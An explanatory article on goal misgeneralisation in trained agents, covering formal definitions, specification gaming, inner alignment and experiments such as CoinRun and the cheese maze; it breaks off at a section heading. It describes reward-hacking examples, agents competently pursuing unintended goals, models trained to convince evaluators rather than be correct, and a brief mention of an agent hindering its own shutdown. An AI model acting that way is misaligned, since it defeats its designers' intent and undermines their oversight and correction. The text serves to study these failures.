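# Capability generalisation without goal generalisation in planning AI agents

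## What are the two ways a trained agent can fail in a new situation?

A trained AI agent can fail in two ways when it meets a situation unlike those in its training. In capability misgeneralisation, it stops acting competently. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but uses them to reach something other than what its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates goal misgeneralisation with an agent that still avoids obstacles well but navigates to the wrong place. A test that measures only whether the agent completes its task can't distinguish the two failures.

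An agent, in this literature, is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a program that plays a video game, a robot, or a language model that operates a computer. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with many numbers that are adjusted in training. In reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of this research, designers write a reward function, which scores how good an outcome is, instead of writing the policy by hand. The agent tries different actions, the reward function scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

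### A delivery robot and a red door

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in a simulated office. The robot earns a reward of 1 when it leaves a parcel on the parcel desk and 0 otherwise. The simulator changes the starting point, the corridors, and the chairs and people in the way between runs, but the desk always stands beside a red door. By the end of training, the robot delivers 97 parcels out of 100.

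The company then installs the robot in a real building. Here the desk stands beside a grey door at the far end of the floor, and the red door opens onto a stairwell. Researchers call such a difference between the situations met in training and those met afterwards a distribution shift. The job is the same as before. The robot might now do any of the following, with invented figures for 100 deliveries:

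| Behaviour in the new building | Parcels on the desk | Parcels at the red door | Parcels anywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the desk in its new place | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| Breaks down | 3 | 5 | 92 |
| Travels competently to the red door | 2 | 95 | 3 |

A trained agent can fail in a new situation by no longer acting competently, which is capability misgeneralisation, or by competently pursuing the wrong goal, which is goal misgeneralisation. A parcel-delivery robot with the first fault might go in circles, wedge itself against a coat stand and drop things. A robot with the second might take a sensible route to the red door, steer round furniture it has never met, and set the parcel down neatly in front of the stairwell instead of at its intended destination. The rewards are similar, 3 in one case and 2 in the other, so someone who looked only at the reward would take them for the same fault.

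The intended goal is to reach the desk. Reaching the red door is a proxy goal, which leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but to different behaviour in some other situations. In the simulator, every trip that ended at the desk also ended at the red door, so 97 successes out of 100 are equally good evidence that the agent learned either goal.

The word "goal" needs care because it can suggest that the robot wants something. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses the term "behavioural objective" for the goal that a system's behaviour appears to serve, whatever is going on inside it. The delivery robot's network may contain nothing like a concept of a door, but "it goes to the red door" is still a good description because it lets us predict where the parcels will end up.

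Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training is over, a system's actions no longer depend on the objective its designers trained it on. The reward shaped the robot's policy, but the policy now runs without it. If the company kept computing the reward in the new building, the robot would keep scoring zero and keep going to the stairwell unless someone resumed training.

### Was the feedback correct?

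People often confuse goal misgeneralisation with an older and better-known problem, specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. In another, a boat in a racing game earned extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It went round in circles hitting the same blocks and did not finish the race.

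In both cases the reward function rewarded the wrong thing. Goal misgeneralisation does not require such a mistake. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to separate it from failures caused by a faulty reward function, because an agent can learn to pursue the wrong goal even when its designers trained it on a correct specification.

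A flawed reward and a misgeneralised goal can produce the same behaviour, as the delivery robot shows. Suppose the company had mistakenly mounted its delivery sensor on the frame of the red door, so that any parcel left there earned the reward. In the new building, with the same sensor on the same kind of door, this robot would also leave its parcels at the stairwell. Somebody watching from the corridor could not tell it from the robot trained with the correct reward. We can distinguish them by using the training reward function to score each robot's behaviour in the new building. As Langosco and colleagues note, an agent that exploits a flawed reward scores highly on it, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it.

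The two failures need different remedies. Moving the sensor to the desk would fix the flawed reward. It would not help the robot whose reward already came from the desk, because that reward was correct on every training trip. That robot needed a training trip on which the desk and the red door were in different places.

Official documents now use the same division, in slightly different words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation" as two ways in which a model can become misaligned, or acquire goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often, because the people giving the feedback had rewarded the wrong thing. Misgeneralisation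 occurs when a model learns the wrong general lesson from its training data.

The boundary is less firm than this suggests, because it depends largely on how broadly one reads "specification". Krakovna and colleagues use the word to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward. In that sense, never moving the desk was itself a specification error, and the robot at the stairwell looks like another case of a badly set task. Shah and colleagues' contrast only works on a narrower reading, where a specification is correct if the feedback was right in the situations where the agent received it. The narrower reading is more useful here because it shows which faults better scoring can fix.

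An agent can also have both problems at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a case where designers specify a goal imperfectly and the agent also generalises badly from it. If the company's reward did not penalise damage, its robot might learn both to throw parcels and to aim them at the red door.

### How the distinction got its name

Langosco and colleagues trace informal discussion of the problem back to at least 2016. Some of it drew on an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced creatures that care about food and love. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished "benign" failures, in which a system does not know how to handle a novel situation and performs poorly, from "malign" failures, in which it continues to act competently but pursues an unintended goal. He added that the line between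 them is not always clear.

The most quoted statement of this idea comes from Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 work on learned optimisation: an agent's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". They imagined an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might reliably find the blue doors, or it might just as reliably find the red objects. A footnote adds that it might also fail to generalise at all.

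"Risks from Learned Optimization" is mainly about mesa-optimisers, a narrower concern than its maze example suggests. These are trained models that themselves search for actions that score well on an internal objective. The paper introduced the term "outer alignment" for the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers intend, and "inner alignment" for the problem of making a mesa-optimiser's internal objective match the training objective. Many people have since used "inner alignment" loosely for any case where an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. This causes confusion, because an agent can fail in that way without doing any internal search.

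Evan Hubinger's later term "objective robustness failure" (2020) covered the wider case, and Langosco and colleagues used it in an early version of their paper. They replaced it with "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah had proposed, partly to avoid confusion with misspecified rewards and partly to keep the field from having two names for the same thing. Shah's group published *Goal Misgeneralization* in October 2022, presenting the phenomenon as a specific kind of robustness failure in learning algorithms. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the term, defining it as competent pursuit of unintended goals on inputs from outside the training distribution, without assuming anything about how the agent works internally.

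### Two axes instead of one

Engineers usually treat robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working when conditions change, as a single quantity. This is reasonable because a single quantity is easy to measure. They can subtract the agent's score on the training objective under new conditions from its score under familiar ones. The delivery robot that breaks down drops from 97 to 3, a loss of 94 points, and the one that goes to the red door drops from 97 to 2, a loss of 95.

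Those two numbers are nearly equal, even though the two robots behave very differently. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note on an idea from Mikulik's joint work with Hubinger that did not fit in their longer paper, addresses this problem by proposing two axes. The first is roughly "capabilities", or how well the agent's skills hold up in new situations. The second is roughly "alignment", or how well the goal it pursues there still agrees with the one it was trained on. A robot that finds the relocated desk is high on both. A robot that reliably finds the stairwell is high on capabilities and low on alignment. The broken-down robot is low on capabilities, and its alignment hardly matters because it does not reach anything.

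More robustness is always better on a single scale, but not when the robustness of capabilities and of alignment are measured separately. Suppose the company responds to the broken-down robot's 3 deliveries by training it more, in a greater variety of corridors and crowds, but still with the desk beside a red door. The robot may now navigate very well and carry 95 parcels to the stairwell. Its skills are far more robust, but it makes only 2 correct deliveries instead of 3. Mikulik concludes that robust capabilities are good only insofar as robust alignment matches them, and that for some systems we might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competence at the wrong objective.

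If an office delivery robot gets stuck against a coat stand with a parcel still on its back, it is in everyone's way, so somebody soon calls a technician. But a robot that makes a hundred smooth trips to an unlocked stairwell appears to be working until people notice that their post is missing. A confused robot can still do plenty of harm if it freezes in front of a fire exit, as can a car that freezes on a motorway. Mikulik claims only that the competent failure seems more dangerous in general, and gives the example of an agent whose skills extend to hindering people who try to shut it down.

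Mikulik admits that the two axes are not obviously grounded in measurable quantities and offers them as an intuitive framing. In a comment on *2-D Robustness*, William_S suggested a way to measure one of them. The method first uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward function that the agent's behaviour in the new situation seems to serve. It then trains a fresh system on that reward until the system does as well as the original agent. The number of training steps needed measures how much competence the original agent had kept. For the robot at the red door, the inferred reward would be something like "parcel at the red door", and a new robot would need a lot of practice to match the original.

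The proposal depends heavily on its first step, inferring the goal. For the robot that breaks down, the inferred goal might be "end up against coat stands", at which that robot excels. Another commenter raised a similar worry, asking whether every failure of capability could equally count as a failure of the objective. One counterexample given in reply was a robot that plans its movements by search, using a reward function that engineers wrote by hand. In unfamiliar surroundings, such a robot often does badly because the search cannot find a good plan. Its goal is explicit in the code, so this must be a failure of capability.

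The same commenter conceded that this does not settle the matter for a system whose goal nobody wrote down. If you assume that a poor planner plans perfectly, you will infer from its behaviour a reward function different from its real one. Behaviour alone cannot be separated into skill and goal without some further assumption. But people who study these systems can usually do more than watch. They can retrain the agent a little, or change its instructions, and see how its behaviour changes. An engineer with the delivery robot could paint the stairwell door grey, hang a red one somewhere else, and count the parcels left at each door.

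## How can pursuit of a wrong goal be told apart from loss of competence?

Researchers have proposed two formal definitions that separate goal misgeneralisation from capability misgeneralisation. One compares two kinds of explanation for what the agent does in the new situation, and the other depends on how quickly people could retrain the agent to do what they intended. The definitions agree on simple cases, but they can disagree about an agent that travels competently to the wrong place and never learned a skill it would need to reach the right one.

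### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues based their definition on an older method for deciding whether it makes sense to describe a system as having goals. That method, from Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018), starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things by their mechanism and others by their purpose. A falling stone is easiest to predict with Newton's laws, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its path. A neural network that plays go is easier to predict from its purpose, because its mechanism is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. For a thermostat, the mechanism ("start heating when it is cold") and the purpose ("keep the room near the chosen temperature") are about equally simple to describe.

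To turn this into a calculation, an observer records a trajectory, written τ, which is the sequence of situations the system met and the actions it took. The observer then works out how probable that trajectory would be if the system were an agent, meaning something that acts to maximise a reward function R. Nobody has told the observer which reward function, so the calculation covers every candidate. It takes the probability of the trajectory under each one and weights it by η_agt(R), the plausibility of that reward function before any observation:

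p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

The rival hypothesis is that the system is a device, which follows a fixed rule d from observations straight to actions, such as "turn right at a wall". The same kind of weighted average, which statisticians call a mixture, runs over all the candidate rules:

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

Langosco and colleagues say that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average over its trajectories there. The calculation also helps to guess the goal, because the probability of each reward function R given the trajectory is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R). For the delivery robot, "parcel at the red door" would be far more probable than "parcel on the desk".

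The term p_agt(τ | R) depends on a model of how an agent with a given goal behaves. Both papers assume the agent takes a best available action with probability 1 − ε and another action otherwise, and they average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose a robot makes 19 moves, each in one of four directions, and every move is the single best one for reaching a certain door. The average probability of this path under that door's reward function is then 1/20. If the observer began with 20 equally plausible destinations, that door alone contributes 1/400 to the agent mixture. Choosing each move at random would produce the same path with a probability of about 1 in 275 billion. On a straight corridor, the rule "keep going forward" might predict the moves just as well as any goal. The agent mixture predicts better than such a rule when the route bends in ways that only the destination explains.

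### The calculation on a small grid

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They constructed trajectories to imitate each kind of policy rather than training any policies. The misgeneralising policy takes the shortest path to where the goal used to be. The broken policy moves at random for 50 steps, unless it reaches the route it memorised, which it then follows.

| Policy | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Probability of being an agent |
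|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders after the start has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The two middle columns are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so a smaller number means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. For the policy that goes to the old position, the difference is 15.9, so its path is about 8 million times more probable under the agent description than under the other. The last column gives p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev), assuming the observer initially thought the two descriptions equally likely.

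For the wandering policy, the printed values of 72 and 69 favour the device description by 3, a factor of about 20, which would give a probability of 0.047. The table lists 0.0674, but the printed values are rounded, and an unrounded difference of about 2.6 would give that figure. The policy that always finds the goal also counts as an agent. Only its high reward separates it from the policy with the wrong goal, so the definition needs both conditions.

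The verdict on the wandering policy is much weaker than the other three. Guessing 50 moves at random among four directions gives a negative log probability of 69.3, almost exactly the device score, so the device description explains hardly anything. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for a system that moved at random for 100 steps. It scored 141.64 as a device and 144.11 as an agent, both slightly worse than the 138.6 for guessing. Their system that ran in circles for 25 steps was much more clearly a device, scoring 18.01 as a device and 37.48 as an agent. "Device" therefore covers both simple repetitive behaviour and random movement. This matters little here, because a delivery robot that circles a coat stand and one that jitters on the spot have both lost their competence.

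A bigger difficulty is that the answer depends on which explanations the observer considers. In another of Orseau and colleagues' examples, a system heads for one balloon, then turns towards another before it arrives. Treating the system as a device gives a score of 64.5, where lower means a better fit. Treating it as an agent that can have only one goal gives 92.1, so it looks like a device. If the agent may occasionally switch goals, the same path scores 30.3, and the system looks like an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this, so they call their definition of agency relative.

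Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over objectives is generally hard and that the calculations quickly become intractable in large, complex environments. For their video-game agents, they instead proposed a likely goal and compared the agents' behaviour with it.

### What a little retraining can reveal

*Goal Misgeneralization* replaces the two mixtures with a test of what people could get the model to do. A model is capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to perform the task well there takes little effort compared with teaching it the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewriting the instructions given to a language model, or fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data. A goal is any task the model's behaviour already accomplishes without tuning, so a model may have several goals at once.

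Goal misgeneralisation requires that, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal but its behaviour accomplishes some other goal instead. The paper presents its definition of capability as provisional, in the hope that someone will find a better one.

In a toy example from the paper's appendix, an assistant books flights for a user called Alice by scoring each flight, with one weight each for cost, number of stops and flying at night. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, because she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. But her past choices fit the weights 1, −5 and 2 equally well, and an assistant that learns these will book expensive night flights for her. Editing the three weights would correct this, so the assistant is capable of booking what Alice wants but has the wrong goal. It is not capable of finding the trip with the fewest daytime flights,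 because it has no feature that counts them and no setting of the weights would add one.

This is why the definition requires that the model be able to achieve the intended goal. Suppose Alice had wanted the fewest daytime flights. The assistant would still consistently book the wrong flights, but correcting its goal would not help her, because it would first need a new ability. *Goal Misgeneralization* classifies such a case as a capability failure, and presents the added requirement as an improvement on Langosco and colleagues' definition.

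### A robot that cannot recognise desks

The delivery robot always had a red door to guide it in training, so it may never have learned to recognise a desk. Suppose it didn't, and that in the new building it again takes 95 of 100 parcels to the red door.

This is goal misgeneralisation by Langosco and colleagues' definition. The reward is low, and the routes are efficient enough that describing the robot as an agent pursuing a goal fits them far better than describing it as following a fixed rule. The definition applies whether or not the robot could have found the desk.

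To apply the other definition, engineers have to retrain the robot in the new building and count the practice trips. Suppose an untrained network needs 50,000 trips before it delivers 90% of parcels to the desk. If the red-door robot reaches that rate in 500 trips, it already had nearly all the skill it needed, and the two definitions agree. If it takes 45,000, its skill at reaching red doors barely helped it learn to reach the desk, and *Goal Misgeneralization* would class the original failure as a capability failure. The robot's behaviour before retraining could be identical in both cases.

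It might also take 10,000 trips. The second definition sets no threshold for "quickly", so its answer is a matter of degree, while the first gives a yes or no. Which is more useful depends on the purpose. Predicting where the parcels will end up tomorrow only requires knowing that the robot reliably reaches the stairwell, but somebody who has to repair it needs to know whether to correct its goal or teach it to see desks.

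### Two explanations for every behaviour

Both definitions assume that an observer can separate an agent's goal from its skill in pursuing that goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an observer can never do this from behaviour alone. They studied how machines could learn what people want by watching them, but their basic theorem applies to any policy.

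An agent's skill can be represented by a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function together explain an observed policy π if p(R) = π. For every policy and every reward function, however ill-matched they look, there is a planner that satisfies this equation. The planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π proves the theorem.

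In a less extreme example, a robot at a junction can turn towards the red door or the desk, and it always turns towards the red door.

| Explanation | Reward for the red door | Reward for the desk | How the planner chooses | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal, sound planner | 1 | 0 | Highest reward | Turns to the red door |
| Right goal, faulty planner | 0 | 1 | Lowest reward | Turns to the red door |

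A robot with the right goal would still go to the stairwell if its planner chose sensibly but relied on a faulty map that showed a desk beside every red door. This may seem less contrived than a planner that always picks the worst option. The faulty map would be a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralisation, but every trip the robot makes fits both explanations.

Watching the robot in more situations does not settle whether its goal or its competence is at fault. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who can test an agent in enough different environments can, in principle, work out its goal, but only if the agent plans perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that condition and find that the ambiguity remains even if the observer knows in advance what the agent would do in every possible situation. An engineer who repaints the doors will learn which object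 the robot follows and can then predict its next trip very well, but still won't have shown that the fault is in the goal.

Scientists usually choose between rival explanations by preferring the simpler one, so Armstrong and Mindermann tested that approach too. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. If every reward in an explanation has its sign reversed, and the planner reverses the signs back before it chooses, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows only slightly. Simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes a goal from its opposite. An empty reward function paired with a planner that just reproduces the policy is also among the shortest explanations.

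The paper also conjectures that the explanation we would find reasonable for a person's behaviour is more complicated than these odd ones. This conjecture is the weakest part of the paper. It rests mainly on the intricacy of human biases, but human behaviour is intricate too, and a long explanation could still be the shortest one that produces it. The problem of reversed signs does not depend on this conjecture.

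Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a goal from behaviour requires what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or about which rewards are likely. Both definitions of goal misgeneralisation rely on such assumptions. Langosco and colleagues' grid calculation assumes that an agent's mistakes are random, and random mistakes would not take a robot to the same red door 95 times. That assumption is sensible for many systems, but it would give the wrong answer for the robot with the faulty map, whose mistakes are all alike. *Goal Misgeneralization* assumes instead that a little tuning can redirect skills a model already has but cannot build new ones.

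### Evidence from outside the behaviour

The theorem concerns an observer who knows only the agent's policy. Developers also have the network and know what they trained it on.

Fine-tuning produces a new policy, so it gives information that the old policy did not contain. If a few hundred trips are enough to teach the red-door robot to go to the desk, its steering and obstacle avoidance must already have worked. Fast retraining shows that the fault was small, but it does not identify which row of the table above applies, because a planner with one reversed sign might be just as quick to repair. Knowing that the fault was small is often enough for an engineer, since the fix is the same either way.

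Prompting (giving a language model different written instructions) is weaker evidence in principle. The prompt is part of what the model observes, so a complete description of its policy already includes its response to every possible prompt. In practice nobody has such a description, and changing the prompt is an easy way to find hidden skill. If a model fails at a task and then succeeds when someone states the aim more plainly, it was capable of the task.

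Another approach is to test the agent's component skills separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier measures of goal-directedness failed to isolate it from capability. They define it as the degree to which a model uses the capabilities it has towards a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its capabilities allow − random score)

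Some invented figures for the delivery robots show how this measure separates two failures that earned similar rewards. Suppose that random movement would deliver 1 parcel in 100. The red-door robot delivers 2, but separate tests of its vision and steering suggest that it could deliver 90, so its score for the goal of reaching the desk is 1/89, or about 0.01. The broken-down robot delivers 3 and could deliver 4 at best, so it is doing most of what it can and scores 2/3.

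Everitt and colleagues tested language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025 on tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors. The researchers recorded how accurately each model estimated the height of a single block when that was its only task. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it measured just as accurately while building. Most models did worse than their simulations, often because they took too few measurements.

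A low score shows only that the agent left some skill unused, which could mean it has a different goal or no consistent goal. Combining several skills in one long task may also be a skill in itself, which tests of the separate parts would miss.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside the system. In an appendix, they imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he holds an even better hand. The two goals are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, one could tell them apart by inspecting whether it calculates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. They caution that this works only if the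 program's variables mean what their names suggest.

A neural network has no named variables, so researchers have to work out what its internal activity represents. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B as an agent navigating small text-based mazes. They trained probes, small models that read a particular quantity from a network's internal activity, to recover the positions of the agent and its goal on the agent's internal map. The maps were coarse but roughly right, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with them.

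Engineers can tell a wrong map from a wrong goal by comparing an agent's moves with its internal map as well as the real maze. If a move is a mistake in the maze but sensible on the map, the map is probably wrong. For the red-door robot, engineers could check whether its internal map includes a desk and whether that desk is in the right place. This method is limited because a probe can find information that a network contains but does not use.

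Behaviour alone was ambiguous even in these small mazes. In one version, Arghal and colleagues included a key that opened nothing. The agent reached its goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17%, and three-quarters of its inefficient moves were towards the key. These figures are consistent with either a weak second goal or a simple distraction.

### When a wrong goal damages the skill

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, accepts the distinction between pursuing a wrong goal and losing competence in the abstract, but argues that in real settings a wrong goal may often lead to a failure of capability. Her example is an image classifier for skin lesions that was more likely to label a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. A system that has learned to associate rulers with cancer will do badly on more varied photographs, even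 if it detects rulers well.

*Goal Misgeneralization* lists the same classifier as pursuing a wrong goal, "detect rulers", with its ability to pick out features in images intact. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different skills. The classifier could still find rulers but could not reliably recognise cancer.

A wrong goal can lead to incompetence in at least two ways. During training, a convenient proxy may make a harder skill unnecessary, as when the delivery robot could head for the red door instead of learning to recognise desks. After training, the proxy may lead the agent somewhere its skills do not work. If the robot travels competently to the red door, pushes through it and meets a flight of stairs, it will fail because it cannot handle stairs.

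Hadshar concludes, somewhat reassuringly, that developers are unlikely to deploy systems with badly wrong goals, to the extent that wrong goals come with incompetence. That depends on what the developers test. The delivery robot made 97 of 100 deliveries in its simulator, and more tests of the same kind would have given the company no reason to keep it out of the building.

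## What happened when researchers tested trained game agents?

Until 2021, agents that kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal were mostly hypothetical, like the one in Hubinger and colleagues' maze of red doors. Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained several real ones in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A year later, they expanded this work into the paper that defined goal misgeneralisation in terms of agents and devices.

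The researchers adapted their games from Procgen, OpenAI's set of simple video games with program-generated levels. Each agent practised on 100,000 levels for a total of 200 million moves, seeing only a small picture of the screen. With so many levels, an agent has to learn skills that work on levels it has never seen, because it can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The researchers could therefore change one thing about the game and expect those skills to still work.

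### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the screen and must jump over obstacles and avoid enemies to reach a coin, which earns the reward. In the standard game the coin is always at the far right. For the test, the researchers placed the coin in random places that the agent could still reach.

The agent dodged enemies and cleared obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It sometimes hit the coin on the way. To test whether it was trying to, *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and made the coin invisible. The agent earned almost exactly the same reward as when it could see the coin, so it had probably been hitting the coin by accident.

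The same game can also produce the other kind of failure. In a conference presentation of the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the image the agent received, and the agent lost its competence even though the coin had not moved.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents on versions of CoinRun where the coin was in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. In the test with random coins, the agent trained with 2% (about 2,000 of the 100,000 levels) missed the coin and ran to the end about a third as often as the agent that had only seen coins at the end. This failure became rarer as the percentage rose, although agents died or got stuck more often.

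*Goal Misgeneralization* found that agents trained with the coin somewhere in the last 20% of the level could later find coins anywhere, including near the start, where they had never seen one. A little variety in the coin's position was therefore enough in this game, provided that it separated the coin from the end of the level.

### The actor and the critic disagree

The researchers first described the CoinRun agent as having learned to "reach the end of the level". They revised this description after looking more closely at how the agent worked.

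The researchers used an actor-critic method, which trains two parts together. The actor is the policy, which chooses the moves. The critic receives the same image as the actor and predicts how much reward is still to come. During training, the algorithm compares the result of each move with the critic's prediction. If the result is better than predicted, the algorithm makes that move more likely in similar situations, and if it is worse, less likely. After training, the actor chooses moves without using the critic.

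To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Predicting reward this way had worked well in training because there was always a coin near the end wall.

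The researchers then tested the actor by making the end wall permeable. If it had learned to seek the place the critic rated highest, it should have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through. Instead, it went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. In a typical run, the critic's prediction was highest just before the agent reached the wall.

The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but its critic had learned to value the wall and its actor had learned to move right. The actor and critic differed even though they shared most of their network and had trained on the same levels. Koch and colleagues point out that such differences could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned the correct values.

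This experiment also bears on whether the agent had a wrong goal or just a wrong belief. An agent that wanted the coin and mistakenly expected to find it at the wall should have stopped there to look for it. The agent's critic did make that kind of mistake, yet the actor ran straight past the place where the critic expected the reward. The actor might have had some other false belief, but expecting the coin at the wall does not explain what it did.

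In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues had earlier found signs that the critic of a CoinRun agent they had trained valued the coin. They were looking at ordinary levels, where the coin was next to the wall. When Koch's team used the same tools on levels with the coin elsewhere, most of those signs disappeared. Hilton's agent also ran past the coin in the team's modified game, just as their own agent had. Inspecting an agent's internals can therefore mislead in the same way as watching its behaviour, if the inspection covers only situations like those in training.

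### Cheese in the corner

The next game was a maze containing a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent ignored it and still found its way to the upper right corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later rebuilt this maze to test adversarial training, which finds the levels where an agent does worst.

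The description "go to the corner" does not fit every agent. The team trained 15 versions, which differed in how much the cheese's position varied during training. For one, the cheese was always in the corner square, for another it could be anywhere in the 2-by-2 block at the corner, and so on up to a 15-by-15 block. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the agent trained with the 5-by-5 block in detail.

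They ran it through about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separated at some point, so that the agent had to choose. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Its choice depended on the maze. Using only three distances, a simple statistical model could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
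- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the point where the routes separated
- the number of steps from that point to the cheese

The agent was less likely to pursue cheese that was farther away by any of these measures. Even when the number of steps was the same, it was more likely to pursue cheese that looked closer on the screen, although only the number of steps matters for finding a good route. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent had several goals and that its surroundings determined which one it pursued.

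The researchers also looked inside the network. At one layer, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of numbers that roughly correspond to positions on the screen) tracked where the cheese was. The researchers could often steer the agent towards a place they chose by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in one of these channels. The agent could certainly detect the cheese, even though it sometimes walked away from it. Its skill at finding cheese was intact, which is hard to establish from behaviour alone when an agent ignores something.

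The agents trained with the cheese in the corner square or the 2-by-2 block were closer to the original description, and did not pursue cheese outside the upper right part of the maze. So a fairly small difference in where the cheese is during training can determine whether an agent ends up with one simple wrong goal or a mixture of the right goal and a wrong one.

### A yellow line or a yellow gem

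In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the agent had to choose between an object and a place. Koch and colleagues tested a choice between two features of an object. In the 2022 version of this experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 runs, so it seemed to have learned to look for the colour rather than the shape.

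The training did not establish which of these was right. The agent had the wrong goal if the designers wanted a line, but not if they wanted something yellow. The maze therefore tests which feature an agent tends to prefer, and the agent's choice counts as a failure only once the designers state what they intended.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated the source of this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that the game shrinks the picture before the agent sees it, which made the line objects vanish about half the time and the gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent might have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line. To test this, they built a simpler maze with new objects that stayed visible. The first agent they trained there still preferred the yellow gem, so poor visibility was not the whole explanation.

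The researchers then trained more than 1,000 agents. A digital image stores colour as separate amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by looking only for green or only for red. When the researchers replaced the red line in the test with a green one, many agents preferred it to the yellow gem. Those agents had apparently learned to find yellow things by their green component, which a green line also has.

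If that is right, the agent had no concept of yellow and had picked one of the colour channels more or less arbitrarily, so it is misleading to say that it prefers colour to shape. When 100 agents trained on a yellow line against a black background had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, although their training differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes its random choices. This explanation does not fit every agent. One preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so shape may have influenced its choices.

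In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, maze agents trained in one or two stages generalised by shape more than by colour, the opposite of the 2022 result.

### Keys that open nothing

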